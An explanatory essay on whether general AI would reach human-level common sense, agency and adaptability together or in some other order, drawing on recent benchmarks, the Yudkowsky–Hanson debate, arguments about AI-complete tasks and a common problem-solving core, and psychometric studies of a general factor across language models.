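# Whether general AI would acquire common sense, agency and adaptability together or in a non-human order

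## What would it mean for an AI to acquire human-level abilities all at once?

Current AI systems solve some problems that have defeated experts for decades but still fail some questions that most adults find easy. Two publications from 24 November 2026 give an example of each.

One was a proof in geometry. In 1957 the Swiss mathematician Hugo Hadwiger conjectured that eight smaller copies of any solid shape without dents or holes, such as an egg or a cube, are enough to cover the original. According to Infobae's *Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (2026), the best number proved for all such shapes was 16 in 1999 and 14 in 2023. The new proof lowers it to eight. Faisal writes in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Cracks a 69-Year-Old Geometry Puzzle* (2026) that an experimental system built around Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's most powerful model, found the basic structure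 of the argument with minimal human guidance. Human experts then simplified the argument, and Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical reasoning step by step, confirmed it.

The other was Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions in text and images. A sample question in Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* is to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four near-identical versions, and a model earns credit for a family only if it gets all four versions right on each of four attempts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that Gemini 4 Carbon, the model behind the geometry proof, earned credit for 80.5% of the families. The best of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

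The comparison is a little unfair to the model. The proof came from a model inside a harness (software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act), whereas the exam allowed no web search or code, and its designers picked questions that are hard for machines. Even so, a person who can prove new theorems can nearly always read a neon sign. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in humans, but often does not in AI.

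Human abilities also go together on a larger scale. Someone with ordinary common sense can usually pursue a goal for days and cope with an unfamiliar situation. So it is natural to expect that a general AI (one able to do most of the cognitive tasks humans can do, often called AGI) would gain common sense, agency and adaptability together, or at least in the order humans do. The November results do not settle whether that expectation is right, because neither measures any of the three abilities cleanly. A geometry proof is specialist reasoning, and about 73% of the wrong answers on the exam came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects.

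### How training and testing work

Most of the systems in question are large language models. These are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. They take in text, and now often images, and produce text.

Pretraining, the first and largest phase, trains the network to predict the next piece of text. As The Yale Review describes it, the network receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a separate program then adjusts the weights to make the actual word more probable. If the passage is about a student who got a lower grade than he..., the network should rate "deserved" as likely and "grapes" as unlikely. As a by-product, this process stores a good deal of information about everyday life in the weights.

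Reinforcement learning comes later. The model produces whole answers or chains of actions, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and engineers call training that uses such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from examples or experience in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given the meanings of three invented words can use those words for as long as the meanings remain in the conversation.

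Much of the evidence about AI abilities consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with a scoring rule. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems that runs up to research level. Such scores need careful interpretation. The Yale Review recounts a 2025 result from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to primary-school word problems (for example, that five of the kiwis in a sum about kiwis were smaller than average) and found that every model they tested did substantially worse.

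### The three abilities, one at a time

Common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgement about objects, people and situations that nearly all adults share. A test of it alone would use short questions about ordinary situations, with nothing to carry out and no new skill to learn. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) has a good specimen, in which a man who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk. The nearest thing to common sense without agency or adaptability is a reference work. An encyclopedia of everyday facts could include the fact that a car does not reach the garage when its owner goes there on foot, and it would still pursue no goal and learn nothing until an editor revised it. (The case is imperfect, because common sense includes seeing which fact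 matters, and an encyclopedia leaves that to the reader.)

Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions and correcting course without a person dictating each step. To test agency alone, an examiner would set a long task of a familiar kind, give one instruction at the start, and supply every fact the task requires. A thermostat has minimal agency, because it compares a room's temperature with a target, switches the heating on or off, and keeps correcting for years with no information except the temperature. Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, is a richer case, since it chose moves to reach a win dozens of moves ahead. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not apply its skill to other kinds of problem unless humans substantially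 reprogrammed it. They add that it and the other AI systems of the time lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old.

Adaptability is the ability to become competent at an unfamiliar task from little experience and to retain what was learned. An examiner can test the first part by inventing a game and counting the attempts a player needs to become competent. Testing retention requires a second test later, after the player has learned other things. In-context learning on its own allows quick learning but does not provide lasting retention. A program that can recognise a new handwritten character after seeing one example, and that stores the example, is a quick learner in this sense. It has no goals and no other knowledge, even of what writing is for.

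These cases show that the three abilities are distinct, but not that an AI could have one at human level without the others. A thermostat controls only one variable in one room, whereas running a household for a month seems to require a lot of everyday knowledge and the ability to learn along the way where things are and what the neighbours will tolerate. If so, nothing could have human-level agency without a large share of the other two abilities. This is one argument for the package view, which holds that common sense, agency and adaptability share causes or depend on each other, and so reach human level at about the same time. However, Adams and colleagues cite a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that a design can meet some of the requirements for general intelligence with no guarantee that anyone can extend it to the rest without losing what it already does.

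### Human-level at what, and compared with whom?

"Human-level" here means matching a stated human reference group, such as typical adults or experts, on a stated set of tasks, because the term has no meaning until both are specified. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply automating most of the tasks that people do for pay (quoted in Adams et al.). That is a very wide set of tasks, and the reference group is the workers who do them. The ClockBench benchmark covers only one task, reading analogue clocks. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that ClockBench has 180 clock faces and a human baseline of five people, who read 89.1% of them correctly.

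Whether a model counts as human-level can depend on the measure, as with Humanity's First Exam. Faisal reports that on single attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly, while the human raters averaged 90.8%. The strict measure requires 16 correct answers out of 16. Raters who are right 90.8% of the time on one attempt cannot get all 16 right more often than that, unless they improve with practice, so Astra's 92.4% would beat them on the strict measure too. Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5% could be above or below the human figure. Because people also make mistakes, a model that sometimes fails an easy question is below human level only if it fails more often than they do.

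A further difficulty arises when the test was written for people. As The Yale Review notes, an IQ test or a bar exam rests on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. A person's high score is evidence of many abilities outside the test, but the same score from a language model may be evidence of fewer.

### Order, and the difference between "together" and "suddenly"

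The claim that one ability comes "before" another can mean three things. It can mean that, during a single training run, a network reaches a fixed level of accuracy on one task earlier than on another. It can mean that one generation of models can do the first task and only a later generation can do the second. Or it can mean that AI reaches the human level at one ability on an earlier calendar date than at the other.

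These orders can disagree, because human level is farther away on some tasks than on others. Machines were better than people at long multiplication before language models existed. People learn to read clocks as young children, but AI had not caught up with people at this by September 2026, despite fast progress across successive models. The best model on ClockBench scored 13.3% in September 2025, then 50.1% in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and 66.7% a year after the benchmark's launch, according to Illingworth.

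Acquiring human-level abilities "all at once" can mean acquiring them at the same time or acquiring each one suddenly. Two abilities could both improve slowly for twenty years and reach human level in the same month. It is also possible for two abilities to go from useless to excellent within a few weeks each, but ten years apart. Evidence for a sudden rise in one ability is therefore no evidence that the others will rise with it.

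Whether an improvement looks gradual or abrupt also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a model's accuracy on single questions rises gradually from 90% to 99%, and its errors occur at random. Its chance of answering 16 questions in a row correctly then rises from about 19% to about 85%. What counts as "about the same time" is also partly a matter of choice. A two-year gap is small compared with the seventy-year history of AI research, but large compared with the pace of progress on ClockBench.

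### Two human sequences

One standard of comparison is the order in which these abilities evolved. Simple agency is very old. Bacteria swim towards food by comparing its concentration now with its concentration a moment ago, and their ancestors lived more than three billion years ago. Learning from experience came much later and does not require a large brain; a roundworm with 302 neurons can learn to associate a smell with food. A working grasp of solid objects and of other animals' behaviour is widespread among mammals and birds. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and writing about 5,000. So the rough order of first appearance is agency, adaptability, common sense, then formal reasoning. But the human-level forms of the first three appeared late and in a single lineage, possibly close together, so evolution can also be used to support the package view. In 1988 the roboticist Hans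 Moravec used this evolutionary history to explain why tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that the old skills feel effortless because evolution has had so long to refine them, and that this ease hides their complexity.

Adams and colleagues summarise the four stages of child development that the psychologist Jean Piaget described. Up to about two, infants learn to move, grasp, search for hidden objects and use simple tools. From two to six, they acquire language and mental images but don't yet combine them logically. From six to adolescence, they master classification and number, and after that they learn to reason about hypothetical events. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) adds that infants have core knowledge, an early grasp of objects, space, number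 and other agents, before they could have learned any of it from language. It also reports that psychologists have largely given up distinct stages, because the ages vary too much between studies, but that the general progression from simple to complex has held up. In one of its examples, a child thinks that a row of coins contains more coins once someone spreads it out, and arithmetic builds on getting past that mistake.

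A two-year-old, however, already has some common sense, agency and adaptability, so children do not acquire them one after another. The childhood sequence mainly orders tasks from easy to hard within each ability, and evolution is the better guide to an order between the abilities. Adams and colleagues used the childhood sequence to set the milestones in their roadmap to general AI, from birth to adulthood, but left open the routes between them. Luo and colleagues suggest that a system which skips the simple abilities will be unreliable at the complex ones. They acknowledge that their argument assumes later skills build on earlier ones in neural networks as they do in people.

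### Four hypotheses

- *Together.* Common sense, agency and adaptability reach human level at about the same date. A system at the adult level in one of them and far below it in another, for years on end, would count against this.
- *In the human order.* What came first in evolution or comes first in childhood also comes first in AI. A system that can reason about hypothetical cases would already be dependable at what a five-year-old can do.
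- *In a reversed order.* Abilities that humans acquire late, such as formal mathematics, come early in AI, and those that infants have come last. This is Moravec's paradox read as a forecast.
- *In no fixed order.* The sequence depends on the training data, on what engineers choose to reward and on what a program can check, so it can differ from one system to the next.

An AI that proves a theorem but misreads a neon sign seems to have acquired abilities in the reverse of the human order, but a single pair of tasks cannot distinguish a reversed order from no fixed order. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "jagged" if it performs at expert level on many challenging tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. Jagged models are expected under both hypotheses, so telling the two apart requires comparing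 many tasks. If the order is reversed, AI should tend to master earlier the tasks that children master later. If there is no fixed order, the age at which children master a task should be little help in predicting when AI will.

The answer may also depend on whether "order" means the order in which an AI learns skills or the order in which it surpasses adults at them. A network could learn simple skills before complex ones during pretraining, much as a child does, but surpass adults at the complex ones first, because adults are very good at simple skills and poor at complex ones.

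## Why might common sense, agency and adaptability arrive together?

People give four different arguments for expecting common sense, agency and adaptability to arrive together. The first is that a single learning method produces every ability. The second is that each ability needs the others, and the third is that each makes the others more valuable. The fourth is that a common core of problem-solving starts to work in every field at once. Writers often conflate these arguments, but an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others, so it helps to state the premises of each separately.

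### One learning method for every ability

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who shared a blog, debated how abruptly AI would overtake humanity. Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Hanson is an economist. They argued mainly about whether one project could race ahead of the rest of the world, but they also disagreed about what intelligence consists of, which bears on the order in which AI would acquire common sense, agency and adaptability.

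Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. The prefrontal cortex is larger and there are no doubt many small adjustments, but the gross anatomy has hardly changed. He attributes this to how slowly evolution builds complicated machinery. A mutation that helps only animals already carrying another mutation cannot spread until the other is common, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees. So whatever allows people to do algebra and run law courts is probably an enlarged and adjusted version of something chimpanzees also have.

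A claim from neuroscience gives another reason to think they might arrive together. In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, runs the same basic procedure, and that whether an area handles vision or hearing depends on the nerves that feed it. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues later rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the area that normally handles sound, and cells there came to respond to visual patterns.

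The argument then runs as follows.

1. One general learning method, scaled up, produces all the abilities that set humans apart from chimpanzees.
2. AI developers can find a method about as general.
3. Whatever limits such a method (size, computing power, efficiency) limits every ability about equally.

It follows that a system strong enough for human-level common sense would be roughly strong enough for human-level agency and adaptability as well.

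According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. He says academics like to reduce their subjects to simple essences, but organisms and industrial economies improve through many small things, and he expects intelligence to be like them. He also reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in architecture. Yudkowsky reads the anatomy similarly, but he concludes that small changes to a general mechanism had enormous effects, while Hanson thinks the changes were modest and most of human competence is accumulated content.

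The obvious reply to Hanson is that a general learner can acquire the content by itself. Language models, for example, learn facts about both plumbing and Latin through one training procedure, without engineers writing a module for either. But this reply supports the first two premises in a way that undermines the third. If the learner has to get the content from somewhere, a single method can produce two abilities years apart because training material is plentiful for one and scarce for the other. The internet contains plenty of everyday knowledge but relatively few complete records of someone pursuing a goal for a month, including their mistakes. Lasting learning after deployment may not depend on data at all, since it requires the system to keep changing after training ends.

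A general mechanism can transfer very well to one unfamiliar task and very badly to another, as one of Yudkowsky's examples shows. Garry Kasparov examined about two chess moves per second, yet he was competitive with Deep Blue, which examined vastly more. Yudkowsky infers that Kasparov recruited large parts of a brain that had not evolved for chess, including the visual cortex. But that same brain is worse than a pocket calculator at multiplication.

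The same dispute appears in the comments on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI catastrophe. One participant thinks it very unlikely that an AI would be close to the best in every area, because no human is. The other expects improvements in general-purpose AI to be highly correlated. I think the comparison with humans is weak, whichever participant is right, because a person who practises the violin has less time for chess, while a developer with a bigger budget can train a model on both.

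### Tasks that need everything else

Researchers call a task AI-complete if matching human performance on it would require solving the whole problem of general AI. Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s on the model of "NP-complete", a computer science label for a family of problems where a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving all. Mathematicians have proved this link by showing how to translate the problems into one another. Nobody has a comparable procedure for turning a system that plays perfect chess into one that can keep house competently, so calling a task AI-complete is a conjecture.

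1. Performing certain tasks at human level requires common sense, agency and adaptability, all at human level.
2. There is no shortcut, meaning no way to perform these tasks that does without the three abilities.
3. Having any one of the three abilities at human level is itself a task of this kind.

If all this is true, none of the three can reach human level before the others. The third premise does most of the work, and people rarely state it. Suppose that human-level agency needs adult common sense, but not the other way round. Then, writing *t* for the date at which each reaches human level,

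*t*(common sense) ≤ *t*(agency),

which is an order, with a gap of any length. The two dates have to coincide only if the need runs in both directions. Running a household for a month may well require the other two abilities, but seeing that a car must be driven to the garage hardly requires the ability to run a household. Dependence of this lopsided kind would make agency the last of the three to arrive (or joint last), and would leave the order of the other two open.

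The premise that there is no shortcut turned out to be wrong for chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather discuss poetry. But in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Kasparov may well have used his general intelligence to play chess, but Deep Blue won without any, using a method that did not lead to other abilities.

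Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine able to pass for a person in typed conversation should count as thinking. His test is appealing partly because the questioner can ask about anything, which might suggest that a machine fluent in language would have all three abilities. Fluent language models did acquire much of common sense, more than chess programs had, because pretraining stored everyday knowledge along with grammar. But pretraining gave them little agency or adaptability. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, and its weights do not change when a conversation ends.

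A defender of the argument from AI-complete tasks can answer that machines have not really mastered language while chatbots still advise a man to walk to the repair shop and leave his car behind. That answer is fair up to a point, but if every task stops counting as AI-complete once a machine performs it, the argument can never be proved wrong. Defenders can avoid this problem by naming the tasks in advance, and two people at MIRI have come close to doing so.

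In remarks from early 2021 quoted in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Nate Soares noted that image recognition, Go, Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) and simple programming had once been reasons to think general AI was far off, and that AI could now do basically all of them. He suggested that an AI good at theorem proving would be very close to full general AI. The geometry proof of November 2026 tests that guess. If it counts as good theorem proving, then either general AI is now very near or theorem proving, like chess, can be mastered without coming close to general AI. The underlying model's failures on elementary questions favour the second reading, but only slightly, because most errors on that exam were errors of vision.

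The MIRI post offers as examples open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre and the whole range of work that scientists do in a hard science. It sensibly qualifies the claim by allowing that a narrow system could perhaps do these things in principle, though it expects engineers to find general reasoners first in practice. For chess, engineers found a narrow system decades before they found anything general. Surgery has no fixed rules and no simulator that covers every surprise, so a narrow system may be much harder to find there. The premise looks false for tasks with fixed rules and a clear score, but it is still open for messier ones.

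### Abilities that multiply each other

Abilities could also arrive together because developers who have built some of them have a strong reason to add the rest. The 2024 post *Real AGI* defines general AI as an entity with reasoning, reflection (thinking about its own thinking), autonomy and continuous learning. Its author, who has studied complex cognition in the brain for more than twenty years, thinks human ability comes from several brain systems working in synergy. A system that learns can keep the results of slow, compute-heavy reasoning and use good strategies it has learned to reason faster the next time.

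1. Memory, planning and learning each raise the value of the others.
2. Adding the missing ones to a language model is easy compared with building the language model.
3. Developers add whatever is both valuable and easy.

So the full set should follow soon after the first useful system.

The post contains no formula, but a toy one shows why synergy would matter for timing. Suppose a system's usefulness is the product of its memory, planning and learning, each scored from 0 to 1, with memory and planning at 0.9 and learning at 0.1. Usefulness is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Raising memory to 1.0 lifts it to 0.09, a gain of about 11%. The same improvement in learning, from 0.1 to 0.2, doubles it to 0.162. If abilities do multiply, money and talent should flow to the weakest one and the gaps should shrink, whereas developers could keep improving the strongest one if abilities only added up.

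Most of the objections in the comments were to the word "easy". One reader doubted that integration would be easier than building a language model. Another argued that people are terrible at assembling minds from parts, that only optimisation with very little built-in structure has ever worked, and that a system would have to learn the connections between its parts because engineers could not write them by hand. The author conceded much of this, having found joining such components "a nightmare" on two projects, but replied that language models change the problem because a fairly general part is much better at controlling the other parts and using their output. A third participant pointed to recent successes in using language models to control robots, and to how quickly image input had become standard.

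When one sceptic wrote in that thread that language-model agents did not seem useful for anything, the author agreed but predicted that they would be. That prediction was right, and models now routinely work inside a harness, as the one behind the geometry proof did. But some of the parts have proved harder than others. The post distinguishes four kinds of human learning: working memory, the gradual updating of knowledge and habits, memory for particular episodes, and learning from reward. The author credited the language-model agents of 2024 with "one and a fraction" of these. A file of notes is an easy substitute for remembering episodes, but it cannot replace a gradual change in habits.

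Even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason for the abilities to emerge together. Separate engineering efforts produce them one at a time, and completing the set takes as long as building the hardest one. Strong incentives shorten that time but don't put an upper limit on it; developers have had such incentives to build household robots for decades.

### A core that works everywhere

The last of the four arguments is about what a system has inside it once it has learned enough. Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* defines the event in its title as a point in training when an AI's capabilities generalise across many domains but its alignment (roughly, its tendency to do what its makers intend) does not. Only the claim about capabilities is relevant to the order in which abilities arrive.

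The term "attractor well" comes from Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which describes good thinking as a basin that systems slide into from many starting points. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as different sums about apples reflect the same few laws of arithmetic. Yudkowsky similarly says in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated cognitive machines work. On his account, reality "hits back" when a wrong belief leads to a failed prediction, and training then corrects both the belief and the faulty way of forming it.

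1. There is a relatively simple core of general problem-solving.
2. Training on enough varied tasks pushes a system towards it.
3. Once a system has enough of the core, it works in domains that the training never covered.

On this view, common sense, agency and adaptability are three uses of the same core ability. Once an AI acquired that ability, it would simultaneously get better at finding out how the world works, choosing actions by their effects and coping with novelty.

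The evidence comes from a single case, the human species. Soares observes that nobody had to breed generations of rocket engineers before people could land on the Moon. He also notes that the arrival of humans sharply changed the long-running trends in several animal records, such as top airspeed and the weight of cargo an animal can move. According to the 2023 MIRI post, humans evolved abilities that unlocked all the sciences at once, although evolution had never selected for any of those sciences.

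Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, offers a different explanation of the kink. In most species, everything an animal learns dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans also pass on what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives in the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biology. On this account, human progress took off when learning began to accumulate, without needing a sudden change in the brain. Pope attributes the breadth of human abilities to science, which he describes as the work of many generations in widening humanity's own "training data". He concludes that evolution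 gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in generality without a matching extension of the data.

That objection challenges the third premise, that the core carries over to domains outside the training. It's a good objection because it explains the same facts with a mechanism that everyone accepts. It also greatly weakens the analogy, since AI developers don't discard what a system has learned after every small step of training.

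The shorter of two replies is in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, which objects to Pope's further conclusion that forecasters should stop citing evolution altogether. It argues that if an analogy becomes worthless once someone understands the mechanism behind it and finds that it doesn't directly apply, then nearly all arguments from comparable cases must be rejected, and that sceptics do not apply this standard elsewhere. This is a reasonable objection to the standard of evidence, but it does not address Pope's explanation of the human case.

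In the longer reply, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) engages with the explanation by arguing that passing ideas on is only one of three ingredients of progress. People also select the good ideas and build new ones on them without any obvious limit. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They receive no new data, yet they come out with more mathematics because they can tell whether an idea is coherent. He calls this ability discernment and notes that it improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers. He argues that the three ingredients together work in any orderly domain, just as one scientific method served both seventeenth-century physics and modern biotechnology.

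If Byrnes is right, an AI can gain new abilities without new data, and the core argument survives in a changed form. He thinks an AI is general when it can work out for itself how to do things it could not do before, which is very nearly the definition of adaptability. On his version, adaptability triggers the other two abilities. An AI could have plenty of knowledge and a fair amount of agency for years before it became adaptable.

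In January 2025, Byrnes thought that no publicly available model had the three ingredients together to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake within a conversation, but it could not permanently unlearn the mistaken belief as a person can. He also suspected that training on checkable problems had taught models to judge their work mainly in fields where a program can check the answer. The geometry proof does not settle whether this has changed, because human experts and Lean 4 both checked it.

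### Reasons to expect separate arrival

Three works from outside this dispute give positive grounds for thinking that the abilities come apart.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become competent at practically everything without any single system pursuing its own goals. He pictures a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One designs proteins, another translates documents, and others develop new services. The collection is general because it can extend itself to any task people ask for, but nothing in it needs a long-term plan. Drexler also objects that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. A service can excel at its task without learning anything while performing it, because the learning happened earlier, in the laboratory.

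Drexler disputes the premise that broad human-level performance requires agency and adaptability in the same system. He also gives developers a reason not to combine all three traits in one system, which the synergy argument assumes they will do. So far, developers have mostly done the opposite. *Real AGI* describes autonomy as very useful for getting things done efficiently, and developers evidently agree, because they have put great effort into agents that take over a whole job. But the popularity of these agents doesn't refute Drexler's claim that unified agents are unnecessary, since he didn't claim that nobody would build them.

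The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes the opposite separation in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023). He describes modern AI as separating the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent in doing so. A dishwasher cleans plates well without understanding them, partly because people have built a box around it in which simple movements are enough. Floridi calls this "enveloping", and thinks that much of AI's success comes from adapting the world to the machine. If he is right, the premise that successful action requires common sense is false wherever someone has prepared the environment.

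How far this applies depends on what agency means. In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, Floridi defined an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change its own rules of behaviour. He calls the last of these adaptability. He therefore separates agency from intelligence but treats adaptability as part of agency. His definition requires much less than the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps in an unprepared environment. A robot mower in a fenced garden is an agent in his sense, but it is poor evidence about an AI that has to run a building site.

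*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, offers the most direct evidence because it draws on studies of human brains. The paper distinguishes formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Functional competence requires reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of the situation and understanding other people. In humans, the two competences depend on different brain mechanisms. Some people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic, play chess and handle social situations. In brain scans, the regions that respond to sentences show little activity during arithmetic and logic puzzles.

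These findings count against the simplest form of the premise that one general mechanism produces every human ability. Mountcastle's proposal is still compatible with them, because a uniform cortex could divide into specialised regions as it learns. The findings also explain why language turned out not to be AI-complete. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of the time to be close to human in formal competence but patchy in functional competence, and expected that improving functional competence would need something beyond more next-word prediction. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with large gains in reasoning, which fits that expectation fairly well. These gains do not show that the abilities need separate systems, because they came in the same networks that produce the sentences, and Mahowald and colleagues had allowed for specialisation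 that develops within a single network.

### Observations that could decide between them

Each argument has consequences that one could check without waiting for general AI.

| Argument | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One learning method | Bigger models trained in the same way improve at all three abilities by similar amounts | Scaling lifts one ability for years and barely moves another |
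| Mutual dependence | No AI matches adults on long, open-ended projects while it lacks their common sense or their ability to learn on the job | An AI that reliably completes such projects but fails at everyday judgement |
| Synergy | Effort shifts to the weakest ability, and usefulness jumps when that ability improves | The weakest ability improves a lot, and the system as a whole is hardly more useful |
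| A common core | Progress appears in fields that the training did not cover, at about the same time as in those it did | Progress stops at the edge of the training data |
| Services without a unified agent | Collections of narrow tools match single agents across a wide range of work | Tools need so much human coordination that agents displace them |
| Agency without intelligence | Agents do well in prepared settings and much worse in unprepared ones | The gap between the two settings disappears while common sense stays weak |
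| Language apart from thought | Fluency reaches the adult level well before reasoning and social judgement, which need training of their own | More next-word prediction alone closes the gap |

The first row looks the easiest to check, since it needs only the scores of many models on many tests, but those scores are easy to misread. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, that fits both a single learning method and Hanson's toolbox. Hanson has pointed out that when most tasks draw on many of the same tools, people with better tools will do better at nearly everything, even if the quality of each tool varies independently of the rest.

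## Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others too. The same is true of people. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. Researchers now apply his methods to language models, treating each model like a person who has taken a series of tests. They usually find a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across the tests, and it often accounts for more of the variation than it does in people. How much this supports the package view depends on what information the analysis leaves out.

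### How researchers extract a general factor

Analysts start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. To make the tests comparable, they subtract each test's average score and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Each entry then shows how far a model is above or below the average on that test. Next, they calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, which ranges from −1 (the better a model does on one test, the worse it does on the other) to 1 (perfect agreement).

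Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that differs most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and researchers treat it as the general factor if it accounts for a large share of the total variance. When all *K* tests correlate with each other equally, at *r*, that share is

(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*.

If five tests were uncorrelated, the first principal component would still explain 20% of the variance, because each of the five components would explain an equal share. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of tests would raise the first component's share to 60%, and a correlation of 0.875 would raise it to 90%.

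Factor analysis, a closely related method, is meant to separate what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each. It gives every test a loading, which in the one-factor case is the test's correlation with the factor. If two tests correlate more strongly than the factor predicts, they share something else, and the analyst has to look at their content to work out what (Federiakin, 2025, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*).

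*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in human testing. That range is only a rough yardstick for AI, because the share depends on the number of tests as well as how well they correlate. At *r* = 0.5, the first component would explain 60% of the variance with five tests but about 53% with twenty. The AI studies with the highest shares use only four or five tests.

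### From three factors to one

The early results disagreed. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The study had barely more models than tasks, so it was weak evidence for the number of factors. A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because it resembled what psychologists call crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and they found little sign of fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems.

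More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found one large factor, which explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

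Krakauer reports the largest shares. His dataset includes 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, primary-school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

He then found that the factor's share on four of the benchmarks had shrunk over time, from 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, to 80% among seven models from the next half-year, and to 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He links the fall to specialisation, as laboratories stopped simply building bigger versions of the same design and turned to step-by-step reasoning and outside tools.

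The 64% figure is very weak evidence. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test. In his checks on the earlier periods, he shuffled the scores of seven models at random so that the four tests were unrelated, and the first component still accounted for 64% or more of the variance about one time in twenty. With only four models, that would happen more often.

The fall from 92% to 77% on all five benchmarks is better evidence, because it compares seven models from an earlier period with seven from a later one. Krakauer argues that general progress over time cannot explain the fall, because models released within six months of each other hardly differ in date. But only the later period lasted six months. The earlier one lasted about a year, so its 92% probably includes more of the general progress that makes all scores rise together. The average score also rose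 from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the models less room to differ on the easier tests. Specialisation may well explain part of the fall, but these numbers cannot separate its effect from those of the different time spans and the higher scores.

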